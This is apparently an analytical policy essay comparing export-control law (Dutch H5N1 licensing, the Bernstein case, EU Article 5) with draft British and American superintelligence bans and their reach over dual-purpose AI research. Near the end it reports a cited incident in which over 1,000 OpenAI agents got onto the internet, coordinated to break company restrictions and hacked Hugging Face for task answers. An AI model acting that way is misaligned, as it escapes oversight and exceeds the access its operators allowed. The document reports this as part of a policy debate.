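The Dutch government had no direct power to stop publication. Officials thought an export licence was the only instrument they had, according to a presentation on the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). European Union rules required a licence for applied research on listed pathogens but exempted basic research. Fouchier said at first that he would not apply because his group was convinced it did not need a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He later applied under protest. Publishing without a licence could have brought him up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

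The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. The responsible minister's letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), mentions that the American advisory board had by then given a favourable opinion. Erasmus still challenged the requirement in court. It lost in 2013, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would need permits in future. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that judgment on procedural grounds, holding that the lower court should not have heard the case because Erasmus already had its licence.

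No surviving judgment therefore decides whether the research was basic or applied. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier called it fundamental during the dispute but at other times described it as a search for ways to prevent bird flu. Both descriptions could be true, just as a paper on cheaper reinforcement learning could be both basic and applied. The US rule avoids this argument because it depends mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish and intend to. Under section 734.7, Fouchier could have sent his manuscript to a journal without a licence.

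### Bernstein and encryption code

In the United States, the main obstacle to such a licence is the First Amendment. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export the source code, a set of instructions in English, and the academic paper. He sued in 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper. A district judge ruled against the State Department's rules and, after responsibility for civilian encryption moved to Commerce, against the EAR as well.

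In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that the encryption rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court.

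The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, as economists draw graphs, and that source code keeps its protection even though a computer can also use it. The majority did not decide whether object code, the version a machine runs, has the same protection.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling within months to rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 the district judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The withdrawn opinion is not binding on any court, but anyone challenging a licensing rule for AI papers would probably use its arguments.

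### Where AI research stands today

Under the present rules, different kinds of AI work are in very different positions:

| Kind of work | Subject to the EAR? | When it could need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open paper | No | Never for the paper itself, whatever its author knows |
| Open weights | Generally not, if anyone may download them and pass them on | Only if the terms of release prevent them from counting as published |
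| Unpublished company research | Yes | When it goes abroad or to a foreign person, and a list, catch-all or letter applies |
| Internal discussion | Only if it contains technology or source code | As for unpublished research, and never between US persons in the United States |

Open weights are the least certain of these. Developers often release them with conditions, and one that forbade users to share the model further would be a restriction on dissemination. Weights also have a weaker claim than papers to protection as speech. They consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation, so they resemble the object code that the Bernstein judges left out of their ruling.

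### Work that crosses no border

The last row of the table is a bigger problem for a ban. Under section 734.18, passing technology to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export, so no catch-all applies. Two American engineers in San Francisco can give each other any training method, even if one has said he will use it to build a superintelligence.

A domestic ban would need a different event to trigger the duty. The duty could begin when a team hands a method to another project, which is the closest thing inside a company to a shipment. It could also begin when a large training run starts or when someone decides to fund a project. Alternatively, a law could forbid anyone from knowingly working on a superintelligence project, as the US-person support rule does for foreign weapons programmes. That law would apply even if no method were transferred.

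### The argument for covering published research

Supporters of a ban have good reason to want more than export law provides. A country that wants to make a bomb from a published paper still needs uranium and a lot of specialised equipment, both of which export controls can restrict. A developer needs only chips to use a published training method, and each improvement in methods reduces the number required.

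Suppose that published research halved the operations needed for a given level of ability every year. After five years, a system that had once taken 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ 2^5 ≈ 3 × 10^24.

That is about half of what the Shenzhen company in the earlier example could have done in three months with 2,000 rented chips. A regulator that controlled only large training runs would have to keep lowering its threshold and soon be supervising ordinary companies.

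The publication exclusion could also give developers an incentive to publish dangerous research. If a superintelligence ban copied the exclusion, a company could make its most dangerous method legal by publishing it. This is why some proposals, including a draft treaty, would restrict certain kinds of research directly.

The strength of this argument depends on how well governments can control chips. If they can find and stop every very large training run, they can leave papers unrestricted for years, because a method has no effect until someone uses it. If methods improve quickly or chips are easy to hide, controls on computing power will not let them wait as long.

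### The free-speech objection

A law that required a licence to publish AI research would face the objections raised in Bernstein's case. A catch-all control might be even worse than a list. Bernstein could at least learn that encryption was controlled, whereas an AI researcher would have to guess whether an official would think a paper brought superintelligence closer. Many would publish less to be safe. The Ninth Circuit majority found evidence that some people in cryptography had already begun to censor themselves.

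One reply is that even the rule against prior restraints has an exception for national security. The government must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", in the words of a Supreme Court justice whom the majority quoted. People who fear superintelligence would call the damage irreparable. But a paper on reducing the compute needed for rollouts would not cause it directly or immediately, since someone would still have to build a superintelligent system. The exception might cover complete instructions for building one, but by the time those existed, a ban would have failed to stop most of the research.

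A legislature could also correct the procedural faults the majority found. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, a licensing scheme needs short, fixed time limits and quick court review. The censor must also go to court and bear the burden of proof. These safeguards would help, but the phrase "brings superintelligence closer" would still be just as vague.

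Regulating the work is more promising than restricting publication. Writing about a training method is speech, but running it on thousands of chips is much easier to describe as conduct, and so is taking a job at a company that is trying to build a superintelligence. A law limited to such acts could still face a legal challenge, because AI research consists largely of writing code, but it would not require anyone to ask permission to publish. The drawback is that a researcher with a good idea and no chips could still publish it for others to use.

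### The scientific objection

Scientists also object that secrecy makes research worse. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* links open publication to peer review and replication. Both matter for AI, because outsiders need to know how companies train their models in order to find the faults. Controls may also achieve little if researchers elsewhere publish the same idea. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that agencies have therefore imposed few of them. This argument applies fully to a ban by one country but is weaker against an international ban.

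Another difficulty is that researchers often do not know what they will find. Fouchier's team was surprised when the virus became airborne. A knowledge rule that applied only at the start of a project would not have covered that result, and the Dutch licence requirement applied only after the experiment, when Fouchier wanted to publish.

Van der Bruggen suggested looking for dangerous uses when a project applies for funding and continuing to look as results come in. He and colleagues at the Dutch academy of sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult, because a virologist cannot be expected to judge security risks alone. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. For AI, such a body could help researchers recognise a red flag before a method was ready to publish. It could also make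 them less tempted to avoid learning about dangerous uses, provided that asking for advice did not expose them to prosecution.

The harm to open science may also be smaller than it seems, because the leading AI companies already keep much of their training research secret. Their unpublished methods do not qualify for the fundamental research exclusion, and the public loses little if a regulator sees them. A ban could therefore leave academic papers alone, as export law does, and focus on what companies do in private. Unlike export law, it would also need to specify that publishing the results does not excuse a company that knowingly ran a superintelligence project.

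## The European rule on surveillance technology

Under the US catch-alls, a company with doubts about a customer must judge for itself whether it knows enough to need a licence. European Union law instead requires a company that learns of a prohibited use to tell its national export authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a licence. The same arrangement might help AI developers, who often cannot tell what their research will lead to.

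The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) contains the rules and applies in all 27 member states. Each state runs its own licensing authority and sets its own penalties. As in the United States, a long control list covers specified items, and catch-all controls cover some unlisted ones.

### From weapons to surveillance

Article 4, the weapons catch-all, covers unlisted dual-use items for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and for military equipment exported illegally from the EU.

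Article 5, added in 2021, uses the same procedure for surveillance technology. In the early 2010s, security researchers found that governments were using European spyware against journalists and opponents. According to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Ethiopia used products from two European companies against opposition members and journalists abroad. Governments responded by adding several kinds of surveillance tool to their export control lists. But Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out that the EU list included only tools made specifically for police and intelligence agencies. Governments had left out products with ordinary civilian uses because they feared disrupting the trade in legitimate cybersecurity tools.

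Article 5 was meant to help close this gap. It applies to unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" intended for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The regulation defines these as dual-use items "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people, using data from information and telecommunication systems. Article 5 therefore depends on both a product's design and its intended use, whereas Article 4 can cover an ordinary pump because of its use alone.

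### From notification to decision

Either the authority or the exporter can start the procedure. If the authority informs an exporter that its items "are or may be intended" for repression, the exporter needs a licence, much as it would after an "is informed" letter from BIS.

The exporter may instead become aware of the intended use through its own due diligence, meaning its checks on the product, the buyer and the likely use. It must then notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. If no licence is required, the exporter can go ahead. If one is, the exporter applies for it and the authority then decides whether to grant it.

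The regulation sets no deadline for the first decision. Article 5 does not expressly require the exporter to wait for it, but the duty to notify concerns items that an exporter "proposes to export", and notification would achieve little if the exporter shipped them the next day.

An authority that imposes a licence requirement normally informs the other member states, which have 30 working days to review the information, or up to 60 in exceptional cases. If all 27 member states agree that essentially identical sales should need a licence, the European Commission publishes the details, so one company's notification could lead to a warning for every exporter in the EU.

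### "Aware" and "grounds for suspecting"

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the Commission also published as a recommendation, interpret "aware" to mean that the exporter has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. The possibility of misuse is not enough, but an exporter cannot rely on its own failure to investigate. BAFA's *Leaflet on Art. 5 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, non-binding advice from the German export authority, adds that wilfully looking away "may be tantamount to awareness" (quoted by Human Rights Watch). This resembles BIS's warning against self-blinding.

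The regulation is less clear about how hard an exporter has to look for risks. The guidelines describe due diligence as a requirement but only recommend particular checks. Human Rights Watch concluded that the regulation does not compel exporters to search for risks.

Member states may also adopt a stricter rule, under which an exporter needs a licence if it has "grounds for suspecting" that the items are or may be intended for a prohibited use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists ten states that have adopted this rule for surveillance items, including Belgium, which has adopted it only in part. Sixteen have adopted it for the weapons catch-all. Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands have not adopted it for either.

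| Test | What the exporter must know or suspect | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU "aware" | Positive knowledge that the items are intended for a prohibited use | Notify the authority, which decides whether a licence is needed |
| EU "grounds for suspecting" (optional for states) | Reason to suspect that the items are or may be intended for a prohibited use | Apply for a licence |
| US "knowledge" | Positive knowledge of a prohibited use, or awareness of a high probability of it | Apply for a licence |

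None of these tests sets a fixed percentage, but rough numbers show how they differ. An exporter with good evidence of an 80 percent chance that its customer plans a prohibited use would probably have knowledge in the US sense. A German exporter with the same evidence could argue that it still lacked positive knowledge, while a Swedish one would need a licence. At 20 percent, probably only the Swedish exporter would have a duty to act.

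### Facial recognition for a police force

Suppose a company in Munich wants to sell facial-recognition software to the national police of a country outside the EU. The software searches stored video for a person's face and lists when and where that person appeared. The police say they want it for murder investigations.

The company must first work out whether the software is a cyber-surveillance item. Under the guidelines, the software must have been designed mainly, though not necessarily only, for covert surveillance. Software written to unlock phones would normally fail this test, and Article 5 would then not apply even if the company knew that the police would use it to hunt dissidents. Software that can analyse stored video could qualify, but the company would still have to examine what its designers intended.

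It would also have to decide whether the surveillance is covert. Bromley and Maletta doubted that a system using footage from publicly visible cameras could meet this condition. The guidelines leave some room to argue that it could, because surveillance in a public place can count as covert if someone uses the data for a purpose the people filmed don't know about. For example, drivers may expect a traffic camera to record their speed but not to help the police identify everyone who attended a demonstration.

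If the company concludes that the software may be covered, it should next consider how the police could misuse it and how they are likely to use it. The guidelines state that police can use surveillance tools lawfully, including for counterterrorism, but recommend asking for an end-use statement and checking the human rights situation in the country. Red flags include reports that someone has misused a similar product, marketing that mentions covert surveillance, and a buyer clearly linked to a government with a record of repression.

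Suppose the company finds United Nations reports that these police have tortured journalists. These reports are a serious red flag, but they do not prove that the police want this software for repression. A Swedish company would probably already have grounds for suspicion and therefore need a licence. The Munich company could argue that it was not yet aware of any intended misuse, although it would be unwise to stop asking questions.

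Then the police send photographs of opposition organisers and video of a peaceful march for a trial of the software, with a request to list everyone the organisers met. The company now has something close to positive knowledge, so it should notify BAFA and hold back the software. BAFA can require a licence and then refuse to grant it.

If the trial material instead arrived a month after delivery, learning of the misuse then would not by itself make the original export a violation of Article 5. But sending software electronically to a destination outside the EU also counts as an export, so the company would have to consider Article 5 again before supplying an update.

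### Few refusals and little evidence of use

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the latest combined figures for cyber-surveillance items, both listed and unlisted. In 2024, member states received 320 licence applications, granted 293 licences and refused 13. In 2023, they granted 330 and refused 20. Refusals fell from about 5.7 percent of decisions to 4.2 percent.

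These figures mostly concern items on the control list. Three listed categories (telecommunications interception systems, communication monitoring software and intrusion software) accounted for 297 of the 320 applications in 2024. The other 23 include any that resulted from Article 5. The figures also exclude companies that dropped a sale after finding a problem, or that notified an authority which then decided no licence was necessary.

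In October 2024, Bromley and Maletta wrote that Article 5 had seen limited use so far, probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it. When the Commission published draft guidelines in 2023, businesses asked for concrete examples and case studies. The final version included neither, which Mondaq's *EU's New Export Due Diligence Guidelines* also criticised. Bromley and Maletta accepted that nobody could write a complete list of unlisted products, but thought the Commission, the European Parliament, member states and campaign groups could develop real or fictional case studies together.

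Human Rights Watch objected that Article 5 relies on companies to report sales they have an interest in making. It also criticised the Commission for publishing totals by type of technology separately from totals by destination, so that readers usually cannot tell which technology is going to which country. The Commission replied that few companies exported such items, and that more detail could have revealed who they were.

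Even when an export reaches an authority, the authority may approve it. Human Rights Watch sent information requests to all 27 member states and identified transfers of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. Its follow-up, *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), cautioned that the Bulgarian licences it described did not establish whether the technology had left the country, though officials had approved its export. Better notification by companies would not have changed those decisions.

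The Commission has since begun evaluating the whole regulation, as it announced in *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026). The evaluation may produce better evidence on Article 5, but so far there is little sign that the duty to notify has brought many exports to the authorities' attention.

### Would a duty to notify suit AI research?

If developers had a duty to notify, an AI regulator would learn about projects it might otherwise never hear of. The regulator could also compare notifications from several companies to see how their work fitted together, which was difficult when Iraq was buying equipment from many suppliers.

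However, an AI law copied from Article 5 would miss most dual-purpose research. The team with the cheaper reinforcement-learning method designed it mainly to improve a coding assistant. If the law covered only methods "specially designed" for superintelligence, the team would not have to report anything, even if it knew that a superintelligence project was about to use the method. Article 4 is a better model because it has no "specially designed" condition.

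Under Article 4, exporters still don't have to notify anyone unless they are aware of the intended use. A developer who is unsure where the research leads does not have positive knowledge and could stay silent. The European procedure spares exporters from deciding whether they need a licence, but only once they are fairly certain about the use.

An AI law could reverse the two European thresholds. In the EU, an exporter that is aware of a covered end use must notify the authorities, while one that only has grounds for suspecting it needs a licence outright in the states that have adopted the stricter rule. An AI developer with grounds for suspecting that a method would be used in a superintelligence project could instead have to notify the regulator, and need a licence only if it knew this or the regulator required one. Reporting a suspicion would then take fairly little effort, and the regulator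 could save its full review for the projects that worried it.

The grounds for suspicion would have to be specific, such as a request for the method from a team with an unexplained plan for a very large training run. Otherwise nearly every improvement in training would need a notification. According to the European Commission, EU states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering all their dual-use controls in 2024 and issued 18,549 individual licences. An AI regulator of similar size could not study every experiment at every AI company.

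The law would also need to set a deadline for the regulator to respond, since a research team cannot wait indefinitely. For early experiments, it could let the team continue unless the regulator objected within, say, 30 working days. Handing the finished method to another project is harder to reverse, so the team should have to wait before doing that. It should also have to notify the regulator again if the results or the planned use changed significantly. The European guidelines similarly recommend that exporters review the intended use before and during a transaction.

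The objection about self-interest is stronger for AI than for surveillance exports. A software company that notifies BAFA may lose one sale, while an AI company may have to stop a central part of its research. Prosecutors could also later use the notification as evidence of what the company suspected. The law could encourage honest reports by protecting companies that notified promptly and followed the regulator's instructions, and by penalising those that concealed specific grounds for suspicion. It would still need inspections and whistleblower protection to catch companies that did not report.

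A regulator would also need enough expertise to answer the question it is asked. Export officials may know more than the seller about a foreign police force, because they can draw on diplomatic reports and intelligence. But the developer of an unpublished training method usually knows more about it than anyone else. If the developer cannot tell whether the method will bring superintelligence closer, the regulator may not be able to either, unless it has its own AI researchers and can see related work at other companies.

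## Two bills to ban superintelligence

A duty to notify achieves little if neither the developer nor the regulator can tell whether a method will bring superintelligence closer. Bills now before the British and American legislatures largely avoid the need for that judgment. Each lists abilities that its drafters regard as steps towards superintelligence, such as hacking into computers, and restricts AI systems that have those abilities or work that improves them. If either bill became law, a developer could therefore break it without knowing of any plan to build a superintelligence.

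### The British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, wrote the British bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because they lack government support and parliamentary time.

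The second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. MPs appear not to have debated it that day, since five days later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first of its kind.

ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, sets out the offences in full. Its definition of superintelligence matches the one Out-Law quoted from Sobel's bill, except that one word is singular instead of plural. Other wording and the section numbers may have changed before September.

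The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't refer to human intelligence, so a system that was worse than people at most tasks would still qualify if it could disable the police.

Because a ban on the finished system would come into play very late, the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

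- *Resources* are measurable inputs, starting with the computing power of AI chips.
- *Skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
- *Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only one named is automated AI research.

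The Home Secretary would have to specify all of these in regulations and could add others.

### Intention and recklessness

Section 7 creates two offences. The first is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or to "facilitate" its development. On its own, this offence would be narrow, because prosecutors would have to show what the work was for. But section 7 also treats work on an accelerant, and any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill, as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Prosecutors would then need to show only that the developers meant to improve the skill, whatever they thought it would lead to.

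The second offence is acting with "reckless disregard" to the risk of developing a superintelligent system or facilitating its development. Under section 8, there must have been a substantial risk that the person's activities could do either. The person must also have failed to give the risk due consideration, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

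This standard is much wider than knowledge in the EAR, which requires awareness of a high probability. A British developer could commit a serious crime by failing to consider a risk that was merely substantial. One advantage of the wider standard is that a team could not protect itself by avoiding the facts.

Section 8 also makes recklessness easier to prove. It presumes a substantial risk whenever a person's activities have resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or are "materially connected with" one. The draft does not state whether a defendant can rebut the presumption. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. But if the developer had broken official safety precautions in a way connected with the risk, that alone would establish recklessness unless there was contrary evidence.

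The words "materially connected" matter for dual-purpose research because they could cover a team that never trained the improved model. If the team with the cheaper reinforcement-learning method passes it to colleagues, who use it to train a model that turns out to be much better at hacking, prosecutors could use the presumption against both teams. The presumption also works with hindsight, since a result that nobody expected can establish that the risk was substantial all along. The reasonable-person test partly offsets this because it takes account of what the team knew.

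### "An adjunct to research for other purposes"

Under section 7, developers cannot defend themselves against the intentional offence by arguing that they hoped the work would bring benefits, that they complied with a voluntary safety code, or that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

The last of these deals directly with mixed-purpose research. Under it, one prohibited part of a project can make people criminally liable, however useful the rest is. Otherwise, a company could describe almost any dangerous work as a by-product of improving its coding assistant, and the description might well be true.

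The provision removes an excuse, but it does not make all mixed-purpose research illegal. Prosecutors must still show that the defendant intentionally engaged in activities designed to develop or facilitate superintelligence, or to improve a listed skill. The provision also does not apply to the reckless offence, so a court could still ask whether a reasonable developer would have accepted a small risk to build a better medical model.

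The draft has no licensing system, so developers who were unsure of their legal position could not apply for a licence. An exporter with doubts about an order for pumps can send the facts to BIS and wait for an answer, but a British AI developer would have to rely on legal advice that might be wrong. The draft also does not exclude published or fundamental research, so a scientist who posted a training method online could be accused of facilitating superintelligence. A court would probably have to weigh such a charge against the right to freedom of expression.

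### A security team in London

Suppose a company in London sells a tool that searches customers' software for flaws so that the customers can repair them. Customers complain about false alarms, so the product team decides the tool should prove each flaw is real by breaking into a copy of the customer's system. The team trains the tool's model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful break-ins. Training raises the number of test systems the model can break into without help from 30 to 60 out of 100.

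Section 5 covers the ability to "independently gain unauthorised access" to information systems. The team had permission to attack its own test systems, but the model could do the same to a stranger's. Adding a button for an engineer to approve each attack might not help, because the definition depends on whether the system *could* act with no more than nominal human involvement. The improvement would also almost certainly be "material", which the section on precautions defines as an increase that an expert would consider meaningful.

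The team designed the training to produce this improvement, so on a plain reading it has committed the intentional offence, even though nobody on the team had thought about superintelligence and customers' systems are now safer. Prosecutors might well decide not to bring such a case, but a company could not rely on that when planning its products.

Suppose instead that the team had trained the model only to repair flaws. Repairing a flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, so the model's score on the 100 test systems still rises from 30 to 45. Since the team did not design the training to improve the model's attacks, prosecutors would probably have to rely on recklessness. They could presume a substantial risk because the skill had improved, and the argument would then be about how careful the team had been.

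Much would depend on the precautions that section 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour, and identify harmless abilities, such as software repair, that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill through "shared techniques". A team that had followed these rules and tested the model regularly would have a good defence to the charge, unless it saw the score reach 45 and carried on training. The court must consider any failure to act on test results.

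The team could also report the result itself. Section 23 requires the government to create a scheme so that fear of prosecution does not stop people who took the prescribed precautions from reporting accidents. The Home Secretary would have six months after the bill became law to set it up, but the offences would come into force after three.

### The ban on automated AI research

Next, the London team lets its model plan and run its own training experiments overnight. Section 14 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in automated AI research, even if the work doesn't improve any dangerous skill and isn't connected to a superintelligence project.

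The definition covers the aim of enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". This research can include choosing hypotheses, designing models, generating training data, writing the reward mechanisms used in reinforcement learning, and designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage.

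An engineer could therefore use a coding assistant to write training code after approving the experiment's design. The overnight run would be illegal if the model chose the next experiment and started it without human approval. This distinction is fairly clear, and an inspector could check compliance in the company's logs. But the draft does not require the approver to understand the proposal. Its definition of precursor skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, while its definition of automated research has no such exclusion, so the London team might be able to comply by approving a hundred experiments each evening without reading them.

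### What computing suppliers must report

Section 12 would require any supplier of AI computing power to tell the Home Secretary if it "knows or suspects" that a customer is using that power in connection with an offence under the bill. The government would have to publish guidance on the signs that should make a supplier suspicious, much like BIS's red flags.

This sensibly adapts the European duty to notify by making suspicion the threshold instead of positive knowledge. A cloud provider whose support engineer noticed the London team's model breaking into machines would not have to decide whether the work was illegal. But the draft sets no deadline for the government to respond and does not specify whether the supplier should cut off the customer. A supplier that continued the service might be accused of recklessly facilitating the work.

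The government could also designate suppliers, giving priority to the largest. Designated suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one receives and what it is for. They would have to record the purpose only "so far as is known", which does not oblige them to ask, so a supplier could comply while leaving most purposes blank. The guidance on suspicion could partly correct this by treating a customer's refusal to explain a very large order as a warning sign.

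A supplier that fails to report without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty. Anyone who destroys or falsifies the required information in order to conceal it could go to prison for up to two years.

### Defences and penalties

Section 22 extends liability to individuals who are partly responsible for someone else's offence or who take part in activities that contribute to it. This could include an engineer who prepared some of the London team's training data. To have a defence, the engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

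Under General Prohibition Five, BIS has to show that an exporter knew of the prohibited use. Section 22 instead requires the engineer to show that they did not know, and ignorance alone is not enough. An engineer who had asked sensible questions but whose manager had lied about the data would probably succeed, while one who had just done as they were told might not. This requirement would discourage self-blinding, but staff might also refuse harmless work because they could not find out what it was for. The defence is available only to individuals, so a company would have no equivalent.

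The maximum sentence for the main offences, including automated AI research, is life imprisonment. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The court can add up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. A company with a turnover of £2 billion could have to pay £200 million, plus about £274,000 a day. The court must also order the relevant models, data, code and hardware to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

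The draft mistakenly sets no penalty for breaching the required precautions. Section 20 sets a fine for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9), and section 13(7) contains the Home Secretary's duty to review the government's risk assessment. Parliament could easily correct the cross-reference.

### How much of the catch-all remains

Some of the draft's provisions depend on risk, suspicion or official notice, as catch-all controls do. Others depend on what a system can do or what kind of research it is, which makes them closer to a list:

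| Provision | What triggers it | Relation to a catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless facilitation (sections 7 and 8) | A substantial risk that the developer ignored or unreasonably took | Resembles one, with a lower mental standard |
| Suppliers' reports (section 12) | Knowledge or suspicion of an offence | Resembles the EU's duty to notify |
| Suspension notices and emergency directions (sections 26 and 29) | An order from the Home Secretary | Resembles an "is informed" letter |
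| Intentional improvement of a precursor skill (section 7) | The ability that the work is designed to improve | Replaces it |
| Precautions in training (section 13) | Development of an AI system | Replaces it |
| Automated AI research (section 14) | The kind of research | Replaces it |

An emergency direction is the closest equivalent of the letter to Anthropic. The Home Secretary could use one to stop work at a company that had broken no rule, if a model's precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary must give the grounds for the direction and the evidence for them, and the direction lasts at most six months. To renew it, the Home Secretary must review it and explain the reasons to Parliament. These safeguards are better than those for BIS letters, but no second department or tribunal has to approve the decision.

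The provisions that replace the catch-all would do the most to restrict dual-purpose research. In the London team's case, prosecutors could compare two test scores and read the plan for the training run, without having to trace the team's results through other companies to a superintelligence project. But the list, like others of its kind, would cover a security tool that poses little danger on its own, and might miss the more efficient reinforcement-learning method until someone used it to improve a listed skill.

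### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies even more heavily on capabilities. According to Sanders and Casar, it defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. One matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The other can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

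A system that merely matched people at a broad range of tasks would meet the first test. That is a low threshold for something called superintelligence, and some people would say existing models are already close to it.

The bill also bans systems that fall short of either definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, including for use within their own company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

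An American company with the London team's tool would therefore face legal risk as soon as it tested the model. Under the British draft, a team that had improved the skill by accident could stop, report the result and argue that it had been careful. The American bill also prohibits possession, so keeping the model could be a violation even after training had ended. The cheaper reinforcement-learning method seems legally safer because the ban applies to AI systems, not methods. But a coding assistant trained with the method could still be illegal if it greatly accelerated AI research.

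The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason. Recklessness is a lower standard than the wilfulness required for export crimes. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, the same as for an individual who wilfully violates the EAR. Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare these punishments with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

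The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The approval works like a licence, but the requirement depends on how advanced the system is and would apply even to developers who knew of no dangerous use.

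### The sponsors' case

Both sets of sponsors argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so governments must act before one exists. Sobel told Parliament that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Out-Law. Sobel believes that other AI promises large benefits for science and medicine, but that nobody could use a superintelligent system as a tool.

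Sanders and Casar point to recent failures. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents had hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to a task they had been set. Sanders' office also noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay their work if it became too dangerous, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up.

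Cappelletti quoted employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the American bill. One of them thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

These arguments are a good reason to restrict some systems before they become superintelligent. In the OpenAI incident, existing models showed the kind of behaviour that both bills list as a warning sign. But the incident is weaker evidence for criminalising any work that improves the same skill, since companies also need models with that skill to defend against attacks.

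### The British government's refusal

The British government has said that Sobel's bill is not the right approach. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September in support of the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

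The government had already explained its general position in February, when Lord Leong told the House of Lords that existing regulators would enforce the government's AI principles, and that ministers would legislate where necessary without stifling innovation or making the country less competitive (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). In July a minister referred to the work of the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and to a planned bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

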